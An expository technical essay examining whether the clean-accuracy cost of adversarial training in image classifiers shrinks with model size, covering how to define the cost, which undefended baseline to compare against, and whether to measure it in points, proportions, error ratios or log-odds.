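# Measuring whether the accuracy cost of adversarial robustness shrinks as models grow

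## What is the cost of robustness, and what would it mean for it to shrink?

The accuracy cost of adversarial robustness is the accuracy that a machine-learning model loses on ordinary inputs when its developers train it to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a wide neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network classified 95.2% of the test photographs correctly. When they trained the same design to resist attack, it classified 87.3% correctly, an accuracy cost of 7.9 percentage points.

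Whether this loss of accuracy shrinks as models grow matters to anyone deciding whether to defend a model. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 robust image classifiers with undefended ones, Bunzel (2026) points out that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium, while a loss of 10 could make the model unusable. If growth alone reduced the larger loss to the smaller one, developers of large models could make them robust without giving up much accuracy. Testing this first requires some agreement about what to measure.

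### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, usually with changes a person could hardly see. In one set of pictures, the image network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Random noise does much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise more than ten times as large as the adversarial changes made the digits nearly unreadable but still left about half of them correctly classified.

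Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect partly because they add up across many input values. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input value by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. They used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the model's error.

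The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Most studies apply it to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to eight steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's main public leaderboard, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a harder collection with a thousand classes. It has a separate ranking for attacks that limit the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) to 0.5. All of these limits are meant to keep the image's true label the same. The attacker in these tests has full knowledge of the model (the white-box setting).

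### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is training on inputs altered by an attack, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the attacker's change to the image, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, which is high when the model f is wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the most damaging change within the budget. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters for which even that change does little damage.

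No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any pixel that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. Ten are now common, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

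Intuitively, size should help because a robust classifier has to separate small boxes around the data points, rather than just the points themselves, and this may require a much more intricate boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that their smallest networks learned the task under ordinary training but ended up giving every image the same label when trained against PGD, while larger networks avoided this failure.

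Adversarial training sometimes improves accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training against their one-step attack lowered the error on clean handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But that dataset was easy and the attack was weak. On photographs, accuracy usually falls, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss is unavoidable in a simple artificial setting. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

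Developers can choose how much to lose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a training loss called TRADES that has an explicit dial:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term penalises mistakes on the clean image. The second penalises any difference D between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The robustness weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the second term counts. They trained a mid-sized network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β. At β = 0.1 it had 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% accuracy under attack. At β = 1 it had 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 it had 81.7% and 50.6%. So even at a fixed size, how much clean accuracy a network loses depends on how much robustness its developers ask for.

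### Testing robust accuracy

In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. In practice, researchers run a stated attack and report the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly as its robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors.

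The usual choice is AutoAttack, which is designed to work without tuning for each new defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's output scores, so it is useful against defences that hide or distort the gradient. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

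Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. Robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.0% for the Mądry network and from 56.4% to 53.1% for the TRADES network. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

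### What "scale" can mean

Developers can scale up a model by adding parameters, training data, or training computation. These often increase together, but they don't have to. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the number of parameters and the amount of data separately, training networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images.

Training compute depends on model size and the amount of data, and in adversarial training it also depends on the attack. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models with between one and ten attack steps per iteration. Each extra step adds a forward and a backward pass, so two models with the same number of parameters and the same data can differ several-fold in training compute. A robust model therefore usually takes far more compute to train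 than a standard model of the same size.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The network that Mądry and colleagues defended had 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 45.8% under their strongest white-box attack, while its undefended counterpart had 95.2% clean accuracy. These results yield at least three different numbers that people could reasonably call the cost of robustness or the improvement still needed.

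The clean-accuracy cost is 95.2 − 87.3 = 7.9 points. It compares two models on the same unaltered images. The clean-to-robust gap is 87.3 − 45.8 = 41.5 points and compares one model with itself, before and after an attack. Zhang and colleagues call this quantity the boundary error, because it counts the inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Finally, the shortfall of robust accuracy from 100% is 54.2 points. The numbers are linked by simple addition:

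shortfall = standard model's clean error + cost + clean-to-robust gap

or here, 54.2 = 4.8 + 7.9 + 41.5. The cost is a small part of the total, and it can easily move in a different direction from the rest.

An invented example with two model sizes shows how.

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, clean accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| Robust model, clean accuracy | 78% | 88% |
| Robust model, robust accuracy | 48% | 54% |
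| Clean-accuracy cost | 12 points | 8 points |
| Clean-to-robust gap | 30 points | 34 points |
| Shortfall from 100% | 52 points | 46 points |

With growth, the cost falls by 4 points and the gap rises by 4. If the large robust model had reached only 82% clean accuracy, with everything else unchanged, the cost would instead rise with growth from 12 points to 14, the gap would fall from 30 to 28, and the shortfall would still be 46. Someone who looked only at the robust model's own two accuracies would conclude that things got worse with size in the first case, where the cost fell, and improved in the second, where it rose.

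The cost of robustness can't be calculated from the robust model alone, because it also depends on the accuracy of an undefended model. Bunzel observes that papers on robustness nearly always report the robust model's clean and robust accuracy but rarely report the undefended model's accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. These figures give a gap of 18.3 points and a shortfall of 24.7, but they aren't enough to calculate the cost.

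Many findings about scale concern robustness itself rather than its cost in accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, reports that the success rate of a mixed set of attacks and image corruptions falls by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That could happen even if the cost were rising. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer look like their original class even to people. If they are right, robust accuracy will stay about 10 points below 100%. The cost could still fall to zero, since a robust model might match a standard one on every clean image and fail only under attack.

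### A definition

In the invented example, the small robust model withstands attack on 48% of images and the large one on 54%, so their accuracy costs correspond to different amounts of robustness. A fair comparison has to hold robustness fixed. The TRADES results suggest doing this by lowering the large model's robustness weight until it also withstands attack on 48% of images, which should recover some of its clean accuracy.

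Let s be the scale and r the required robust accuracy, under a stated attack and budget. Then the cost is

C(s, r) = S(s) − R(s, r)

where S(s) is the clean accuracy of the standard model at scale s, and R(s, r) is the clean accuracy of a model at the same scale that reaches robust accuracy r. The cost shrinks if C falls as s rises with r held fixed.

Holding r fixed can change whether the cost appears to shrink. In the less favourable version of the example, the large robust model had 82% clean accuracy and the cost seemed to grow from 12 points to 14. If lowering its robust accuracy from 54% to 48% raises its clean accuracy to 85%, then C(large, 48%) is 96 − 85 = 11 points, compared with 12 for the small model, so the cost has shrunk.

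By definition, the cost of robustness shrinks only when the robust model gains more clean accuracy from growth than the standard model does. It isn't enough for robust models to get better at ordinary images as they grow, because standard models improve too.

If no model of size s can reach robustness r, then C(s, r) is undefined, and a trend can cover only the sizes that reach r. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an experiment on spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, that measures computation instead of lost accuracy. It measures how much computation each size needs to hold attacks to a success rate of at most 10%, while allowing accuracy before the attack to change by at most 2 points. When training used a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the robustness target.

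The definition still does not specify which undefended model should supply S(s), or whether to measure the difference in points, proportions or log-odds. "The same scale" could mean equal parameters, equal data or equal training compute. And r could be a single value or a range, and with a range the comparison is between curves.

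## Which undefended model should a robust model be compared with?

Calculating the accuracy cost for a published robust model usually requires finding S(s), the standard model's clean accuracy, elsewhere. Bunzel did this for 186 models on RobustBench's four tracks: 98 in the ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10, 20 in the ℓ2 ranking for CIFAR-10, 30 in the ℓ∞ ranking for ImageNet, and 38 in the ℓ∞ ranking at 8/255 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

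For each robust model, Bunzel looked up several reference accuracies. Some come from Papers with Code, a website that ranks published models: the best model on the leaderboard, the median model, and the best that anyone had published by the robust model's own year. Another is the architecture-matched baseline, which is the accuracy of the same network design after ordinary training. Bunzel took these figures from public model libraries and from the papers that introduced the designs. The mean costs, in percentage points, were:

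| Track | Best model | Median model | Year's best | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.5 |

### What each baseline measures

The first column is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to deploy a robust model, because its alternative is the best undefended model it could use. On ImageNet that model is CoCa, with 91.0% accuracy. But much of the 17.9-point difference may not come from adversarial training. CoCa is an image-text model that learned from far more than ImageNet's labelled photographs, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Bunzel also looked for the best model without extra data, but filtering by the website's labels again gave 91.0%, so the labels probably don't reliably exclude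 models trained on extra data.

The median is harder to interpret. The 105 ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the low end includes models trained on only one or a few examples of each class. A few more weak entries would lower the median and make every robust model's accuracy loss look smaller. Comparing with the year's best model is meant to account for progress in ordinary classification, but the year's best hardly differs from the overall best, because the CIFAR-10 record had already reached 99.5% by 2020.

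The architecture-matched baseline is needed to measure what adversarial training itself does to accuracy and how the accuracy cost changes with model size. The leaderboard baselines don't depend on the size of the robust model. If the baseline accuracy S is constant, the cost falls whenever robust models get more accurate, even if standard models of the same sizes improve faster.

The choice of undefended model affects how much the accuracy gap shrinks as models grow. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that, after adversarial training at 4/255, ResNet-18 had 52.5% clean accuracy and the larger Wide ResNet-50-2 had 68.4%. Compared with CoCa, which has 91.0% accuracy, the gap shrinks by 15.9 points, from 38.5 to 22.6. Compared with the standard versions of the same two networks, it shrinks by only 8.7 points, from 17.3 to 8.6, because the standard versions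 also improved with size, from 69.8% to 77.0%.

### Proxy matches

Bunzel found an architecture-matched baseline for 184 of the 186 models, but only 90 are direct matches. The other 94 use a related design as a proxy because Bunzel could find no published standard accuracy for the exact design.

This is a particular problem for large networks. WideResNet-70-16, one of the largest designs on the leaderboard, has WideResNet-40-8 as its proxy. The first number in these names is the number of layers and the second is a width multiplier. Parameter count grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016, *Wide Residual Networks*), so WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as its proxy. The proxy has 35.7 million parameters, slightly fewer than the 36.5 million in WideResNet-28-10, a mid-sized design for which Bunzel has a direct match. A comparison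 between the mid-sized and large robust networks therefore uses baselines that lack the size difference being studied.

The larger robust network is compared with the lower baseline. Zagoruyko and Komodakis report 96.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a standard WideResNet-28-10 and 95.34% for a standard WideResNet-40-8, partly because they preprocessed the images differently. RobustBench lists robust versions of WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16 that Zekai Wang and colleagues trained in 2023. The smaller one has 92.44% clean accuracy, 3.56 points below the WideResNet-28-10 baseline, and the larger one has 93.25%, 2.09 points below the WideResNet-40-8 baseline. The gap appears to narrow by 1.47 points, but 0.66 of that comes from the lower baseline. Robust accuracy on clean images rose by only 0.81 points, so the gap narrowed only if a standard WideResNet-70-16 would score below 96.81%. Bunzel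 found no published figure for that network. The larger robust network also learned from 50 million synthetic images, compared with 20 million for the smaller one.

On CIFAR-100, the same proxy seems to have caused an outright error. Bunzel reports that the most robust model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zagoruyko and Komodakis give no CIFAR-100 result for this network, and their best network reached only 81.7% on that dataset. The largest architecture-matched accuracy loss on the track, 34.48 points, comes from the same baseline. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy, and the two numbers again add up to 95.34%.

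If the baseline were the 80.75% accuracy that Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured for WideResNet-28-10, the most robust model would lose 5.6 points instead of 20.2. The mean loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is therefore too high. The mean for the ten direct matches, 14.0 points, is safer but covers fewer models.

These mistakes can create trends in either direction. On CIFAR-10, the proxy made the accuracy gap seem to shrink as models grew. On CIFAR-100, it makes the gap for Wang and colleagues' two designs seem to jump from 8.2 points to 20.1. Bunzel checked for bias on CIFAR-10 by comparing the mean gap over all models with the mean over direct matches, and found them similar, at 7.6 and 7.9 points. But comparing averages over all sizes can't reveal a bias that mainly affects the largest networks.

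### Training recipes and extra data

Even a standard model with the same architecture may not be a fair comparison, because its accuracy depends on how it was trained. RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.2 points below the figure that Bunzel uses for the same design. The differences can be larger on ImageNet. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), a standard ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network, reached only 71.8% with a short training recipe. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a robust ConvNeXt-T that reached 72.4%. Comparing these two models would suggest that robust training raises accuracy by 0.6 points.

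Singh and colleagues also show how much the training recipe matters for robust models. Their ConvNeXt-T had 64.0% clean accuracy with basic training. Starting from a trained standard model raised this to 69.4%, adding heavier augmentation (random distortion and blending of the training images) raised it to 71.0%, and training for 300 passes through the data instead of 50 raised it to 72.4%. Together, these changes also raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6%. The gap in clean accuracy between the robust model and any fixed baseline therefore shrank by 8.4 points, with no change in the network's size or training set.

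The choice of recipe for the standard model can also decide whether the cost shrinks with size. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports the accuracy of several network families after adversarial training, after ordinary training on ImageNet, and after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images. Subtracting the robust models' clean accuracy from each standard model's gives two sets of costs:

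| Network | Robust model, clean accuracy | Cost against ordinary training | Cost against pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 70.2% | 4.2 points | 11.2 points |
| ViT-B | 73.4% | 2.4 points | 11.2 points |
| Swin-S | 75.8% | 7.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Swin-B | 76.8% | 6.6 points | 8.3 points |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.1% | 7.1 points | 8.5 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.1% | 6.7 points | 8.7 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |

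The accuracy gap between standard and robust models shrinks with size in all three families when the standard models get ordinary training. When the standard models are pretrained, the gap stays level for ViT and ConvNeXt and grows for Swin. But pretraining gives them more data than the robust models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Ordinary training is also a flawed baseline, at least for ViT. The largest standard model, ViT-L, scored 75.2% with it, slightly below the 75.8% of the smaller ViT-B, which suggests that the recipe suited large models badly. ViT-B reached 83.6% when it was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a method called MAE. With that baseline, its gap would be 10.2 points instead of 2.4.

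Comparisons between families are even riskier. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that the robust ResNet-101 in this collection had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the robust ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L.

The comparison can also understate the loss of clean accuracy when the robust model was trained on extra data, because the matched undefended model often had none. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that additional unlabelled images raised a WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 58.4%. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same paper, one trained without extra data (85.3% clean accuracy) and one with it (91.1%). Against Bunzel's baseline, which used only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, the gap in clean accuracy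 falls from 10.1 points to 4.2. Excluding models listed as using extra data doesn't fully solve this, because RobustBench doesn't count synthetic images. It lists the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model as using no extra data, although that model was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

### Trends over time and trends over scale

Bunzel also gives the mean clean accuracy of robust models by year of publication. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 93.2% in 2023, and on ImageNet from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Researchers also trained larger networks over these years, but these figures don't by themselves show that robustness reduces accuracy less in larger models.

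But a lot changed besides size. WideResNet-70-16 went from 85.3% clean accuracy in 2020, trained without extra data, to 93.3% in 2023, trained with 50 million synthetic images. That 8-point gain, at the same network size, is larger than the whole rise in the CIFAR-10 means. On ImageNet, researchers moved from ResNets to newer designs such as ConvNeXt and Swin, which are also more accurate with ordinary training.

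The yearly means also depend on which models appeared each year. The only 2018 model is the network from Mądry and colleagues. All four 2023 models were trained on at least 10 million synthetic images. The mean dropped to 91.4% in 2024 because three of that year's ten models were trained without synthetic images and scored between 85% and 87%, not because robust training got worse. The other seven averaged 93.7%.

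The yearly baselines have gaps as well. Bunzel gives 93.57% as the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 as of 2018, but Zagoruyko and Komodakis had reported 96.0% in 2016. Bunzel even uses that 96.0% as an architecture-matched baseline. The undefended network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 also scored higher, at 95.2%. The leaderboard is a trimmed list of past results, so any calculation that starts from the 2018 figure understates how much accuracy robust models gave up in the early years.

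### An experiment that isolates scale

To isolate scale, researchers would need to train a standard and a robust model at every size, on the same data, and tune the recipe separately for each model. Otherwise the measured cost contains two errors:

measured cost = C(s, r) − u(s) + v(s)

Here u(s) is the clean accuracy that the standard model loses because its training recipe isn't the best one, and v(s) is the corresponding loss for the robust model at the required robustness r. If neither u nor v changes with model size, the measured accuracy cost is wrong but its trend is right. If they do change, they can create a false trend or hide a real one.

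Published comparisons often vary the training setup as well as the model size. Singh and colleagues' robust ConvNeXt-S has clean accuracy 1.7 points higher than their robust ConvNeXt-T, the next size down, but they trained the smaller model for 300 passes through the data and the larger one for only 50. When both get 50 passes and otherwise similar training, the difference is 3.1 points.

Using one training recipe for every model removes the most obvious differences. *RobustART* (2021) reports a comparison of 49 models from 15 families with aligned training settings. In most families, both clean accuracy and robustness improved with size. But the same settings can suit one model and not another. Heavy augmentation is crucial for modern standard models, yet when Singh and colleagues used it to adversarially train a ConvNeXt from random initial weights, training failed. It worked when they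 started from a trained standard model.

The amount of training data may also favour one of the two models. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) cites work for the claim that robust training needs much larger datasets than standard training. A trend measured on one dataset might therefore change with more images, even if both models were trained on them. Researchers must also decide separately whether models of equal size should get equal training compute.

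*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* comes close to the experiment described here. It trains a standard and a robust model at each size, on the same images and with the same 90-pass schedule. The accuracy cost at 4/255 is 17.3 points for ResNet-18, 11.9 for ResNet-50 and 8.6 for Wide ResNet-50-2. But the recipe was fixed rather than tuned, and with the different recipe in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, the cost rises from 9.8 points for ResNet-50 to 11.4 for Wide ResNet-50-2. The robust versions of both networks are about 2 points more accurate there than in the earlier paper, and the standard ResNet-50 is almost unchanged, at 75.9% compared with 75.8%. The cost rises because the standard Wide ResNet-50-2 scores 81.5% instead of 77.0%.

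## Should the cost be counted in points, in proportions or in log-odds?

The accuracy costs so far are all differences in percentage points. A fall from 99% to 97% accuracy and a fall from 62% to 60% are both losses of 2 points, but the first triples the number of mistakes, while the second increases it by only about 5%. Larger models are usually more accurate, so a study of scale has to compare losses at different levels of accuracy, and the choice of unit can determine whether the cost appears to shrink.

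### Four units

With S and R again standing for the clean accuracies of the standard and robust models, now written as fractions, four ways to compare them are:

- point gap = S − R
- retained share = R / S
- error ratio = (1 − R) / (1 − S)
- log-odds gap = ln(S / (1 − S)) − ln(R / (1 − R))

The point gap is the cost C used so far. The log-odds gap uses a model's odds, which are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At 90% accuracy, the odds are 9 to 1. Unlike accuracy, the natural logarithm of the odds has no upper limit. It is 0 at 50% accuracy, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%.

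Mądry and colleagues trained two networks, with clean accuracies of 95.2% and 87.3%. The gap between them is 7.9 points, or 1.06 in log-odds. The second network retains 91.7% of the first's accuracy and makes 2.6 times as many errors.

The point gap suits someone deploying a model whose mistakes all do about the same harm. If a company classifies a million images a day, a gap of 7.9 points means the robust model makes 79,000 more mistakes a day than the standard model, however accurate the standard model is. Bunzel measures the accuracy cost only in points.

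The retained share suits someone who earns money from right answers or compares tasks of very different difficulty. An 8-point loss leaves 92% of the right answers when the standard model's accuracy is 95%, but only 60% when its accuracy is 20%.

The error ratio matters more to people who deal with the mistakes. If staff correct every wrong label by hand, an error ratio of 2.6 means 2.6 times as much work. The ratio also suits researchers who expect a model's error to fall by about the same factor each time its size doubles.

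No one pays for mistakes in log-odds. The log-odds gap is a tool for researchers who compare models across a wide range of accuracy. It treats right and wrong answers alike, since counting errors instead of successes changes only its sign. It also combines two of the other units:

log-odds gap = ln(error ratio) − ln(retained share)

Near 100% accuracy, the retained share is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so the log-odds gap depends almost entirely on the error ratio.

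### When both error rates fall by the same factor

Suppose that growth divides both models' error rates by k. The point gap is also the difference between the two error rates, (1 − R) − (1 − S), so it shrinks by the same factor k. In the error ratio, k cancels and nothing changes. Here is an example with k = 2:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Robust model, error rate | 20% | 10% |
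| Point gap | 10 points | 5 points |
| Retained share | 88.9% | 94.7% |
| Error ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The log-odds gap hardly moves, and however often the error rates halve again, it will never fall below ln 2, or 0.69.

Whether the accuracy loss from robust training has shrunk here depends on what the comparison is for. A company that switches to the larger size gets half as many extra mistakes from robust training. But robust training didn't benefit more from scale than ordinary training did. Both error rates halved, so the gap in points halved too. That gap eventually has to shrink as robust models approach perfect accuracy, because no standard model can beat a robust model with 95% accuracy by more than 5 points.

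The four units also set different hurdles. Suppose again that the standard model's error falls from 10% to 5%, and that the small robust model's error is 20%. For the cost to shrink, the large robust model's error must be below:

- 15.6%, by the retained share
- 15.0%, by the point gap
- 10.6%, by the log-odds gap
- 10.0%, by the error ratio

This order holds whenever both models improve with size, the robust model is the less accurate one, and all the accuracies are above 50%. The cost then shrinks in all four units if the error ratio shrinks, and grows in all four if the retained share falls. If the large robust model has an error of 12%, the units disagree, because the gap narrows from 10 points to 7 while the error ratio rises from 2 to 2.4.

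### Worked cases

The table below applies the four units to Bunzel's yearly figures. Each yearly mean combines models of different designs and sizes, so the figures can illustrate the arithmetic but can't show the effect of model size.

| | CIFAR-10, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2023 | ImageNet, 2019 | ImageNet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 93.57% | 99.50% | 87.54% | 91.00% |
| Mean of robust models | 87.14% | 93.16% | 62.56% | 77.35% |
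| Point gap | 6.43 | 6.34 | 24.98 | 13.65 |
| Retained share | 93.1% | 93.6% | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| Error ratio | 2.0 | 13.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Log-odds gap | 0.76 | 2.68 | 1.44 | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-10, standard and robust models both gained about 6 points of accuracy, so the gap in points barely changed. But this gain eliminated almost all of the standard model's errors, cutting its error rate from 6.43% to 0.50%, and only about half of the robust models' errors, cutting their rate from 12.86% to 6.84%. The ratio of robust to standard error therefore rose from 2.0 to 13.7, although the standard model now makes so few errors that a handful of test images can change the ratio noticeably. To keep the ratio at 2.0, the robust models would have needed an average accuracy of 99.0%.

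With Zagoruyko and Komodakis's earlier 96.0% as the 2018 baseline, the gap shrinks from 8.9 points to 6.3, but the error ratio grows from 3.2 to 13.7.

On ImageNet, the cost was smaller in 2024 than in 2019 in all four units. Robust models' errors fell by a factor of 1.65 and the best standard model's by a factor of 1.38, so the robust models improved more even in proportion. How much the cost shrank depends on the unit. The point gap fell by 45% and the error ratio by 16%.

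Both patterns also appear among models that differ in size. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, the error ratio falls from 1.57 for ResNet-18 to 1.37 for Wide ResNet-50-2, so the cost shrinks in every unit. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, the smallest and largest robust ConvNeXt networks both lose 8.5 points compared with pretrained standard versions, which learned from more data, but the error ratio rises from 1.55 for the smallest to 1.63 for the largest.

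### Trends that a change of scale removes

Psychologists ran into this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment that tests people's recall after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall gets worse with time under both learning conditions, but it drops further under one of them. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that people forget faster under that condition.

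Loftus showed that the conclusion depends on how the probability of recall relates to the quality of the information in memory, which no one observes directly. If the relation is a straight line, forgetting really is faster under that condition. But if it is a curve that flattens towards the top, the difference in forgetting may remain, vanish or reverse, depending on the curve's exact shape.

Psychologists call a pattern like this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on another. If the cost of robustness shrinks as models grow, that is also an interaction, between the kind of training and the size of the model. Only crossovers, in which the order of the conditions changes, remain interactions under every rescaling of accuracy that preserves order. One example would be a robust model that is less accurate than the standard one at a small size and more accurate at a large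 size. Without a crossover, some such rescaling will remove any difference in cost between two sizes, and another will reverse it.

The ImageNet gap shrinks in all four units, but it grows in a fifth that is also easy to understand, the average number of images per mistake. In 2019 the best standard model made a mistake every 8.0 images and the average robust model every 2.7, a difference of 5.3. In 2024 the figures were 11.1 and 4.4, and the difference had grown to 6.7.

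Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. They showed 100 psychology students and academics an invented experiment with an interaction that a change of scale would remove, and only four people recognised the problem. They also examined 66 interactions from one journal's 2008 volume and judged only four to be true crossovers.

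Wagenmakers and colleagues accept statements about the observed data, and the ImageNet gap did fall by 11.3 points. It is harder to justify concluding from this that accurate robust classification has become easier relative to ordinary classification, because that is a claim about an underlying quantity whose relation to accuracy is unknown.

Loftus found, however, that if the curve flattens towards the top, only a gap that narrows as performance rises is ambiguous. If the gap stays level or widens, the underlying difference must be widening. Accuracy plausibly flattens in this way, since the last few errors are often the hardest to remove. A point gap that grows with model size is therefore stronger evidence of a rising cost than a narrowing gap is of a falling one.

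### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about emergent abilities, which large language models have and smaller ones lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L. Even if p rises smoothly with model size, p^L can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climb steeply.

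Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. Performance on longer answers jumped at the largest sizes when they scored whether the whole answer was right, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities on an earlier hand-made list appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced sudden jumps in the scores of small image classifiers by giving credit only when a network got every image in a set right.

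The same scoring rule can reverse a trend in the accuracy gap between standard and robust models. In the example where the standard model's error falls from 10% to 5% and the robust model's from 20% to 10%, the gap per image halves from 10 points to 5. If a user needs ten images in a row to be right, and mistakes are independent, the small standard and robust models succeed 34.9% and 10.7% of the time, a gap of 24.1 points. The large models succeed 59.9% and 34.9% of the time, a slightly larger gap of 25.0 points.

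In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that the strict metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei also pointed to tasks, such as transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, on which performance still jumps under softer metrics.

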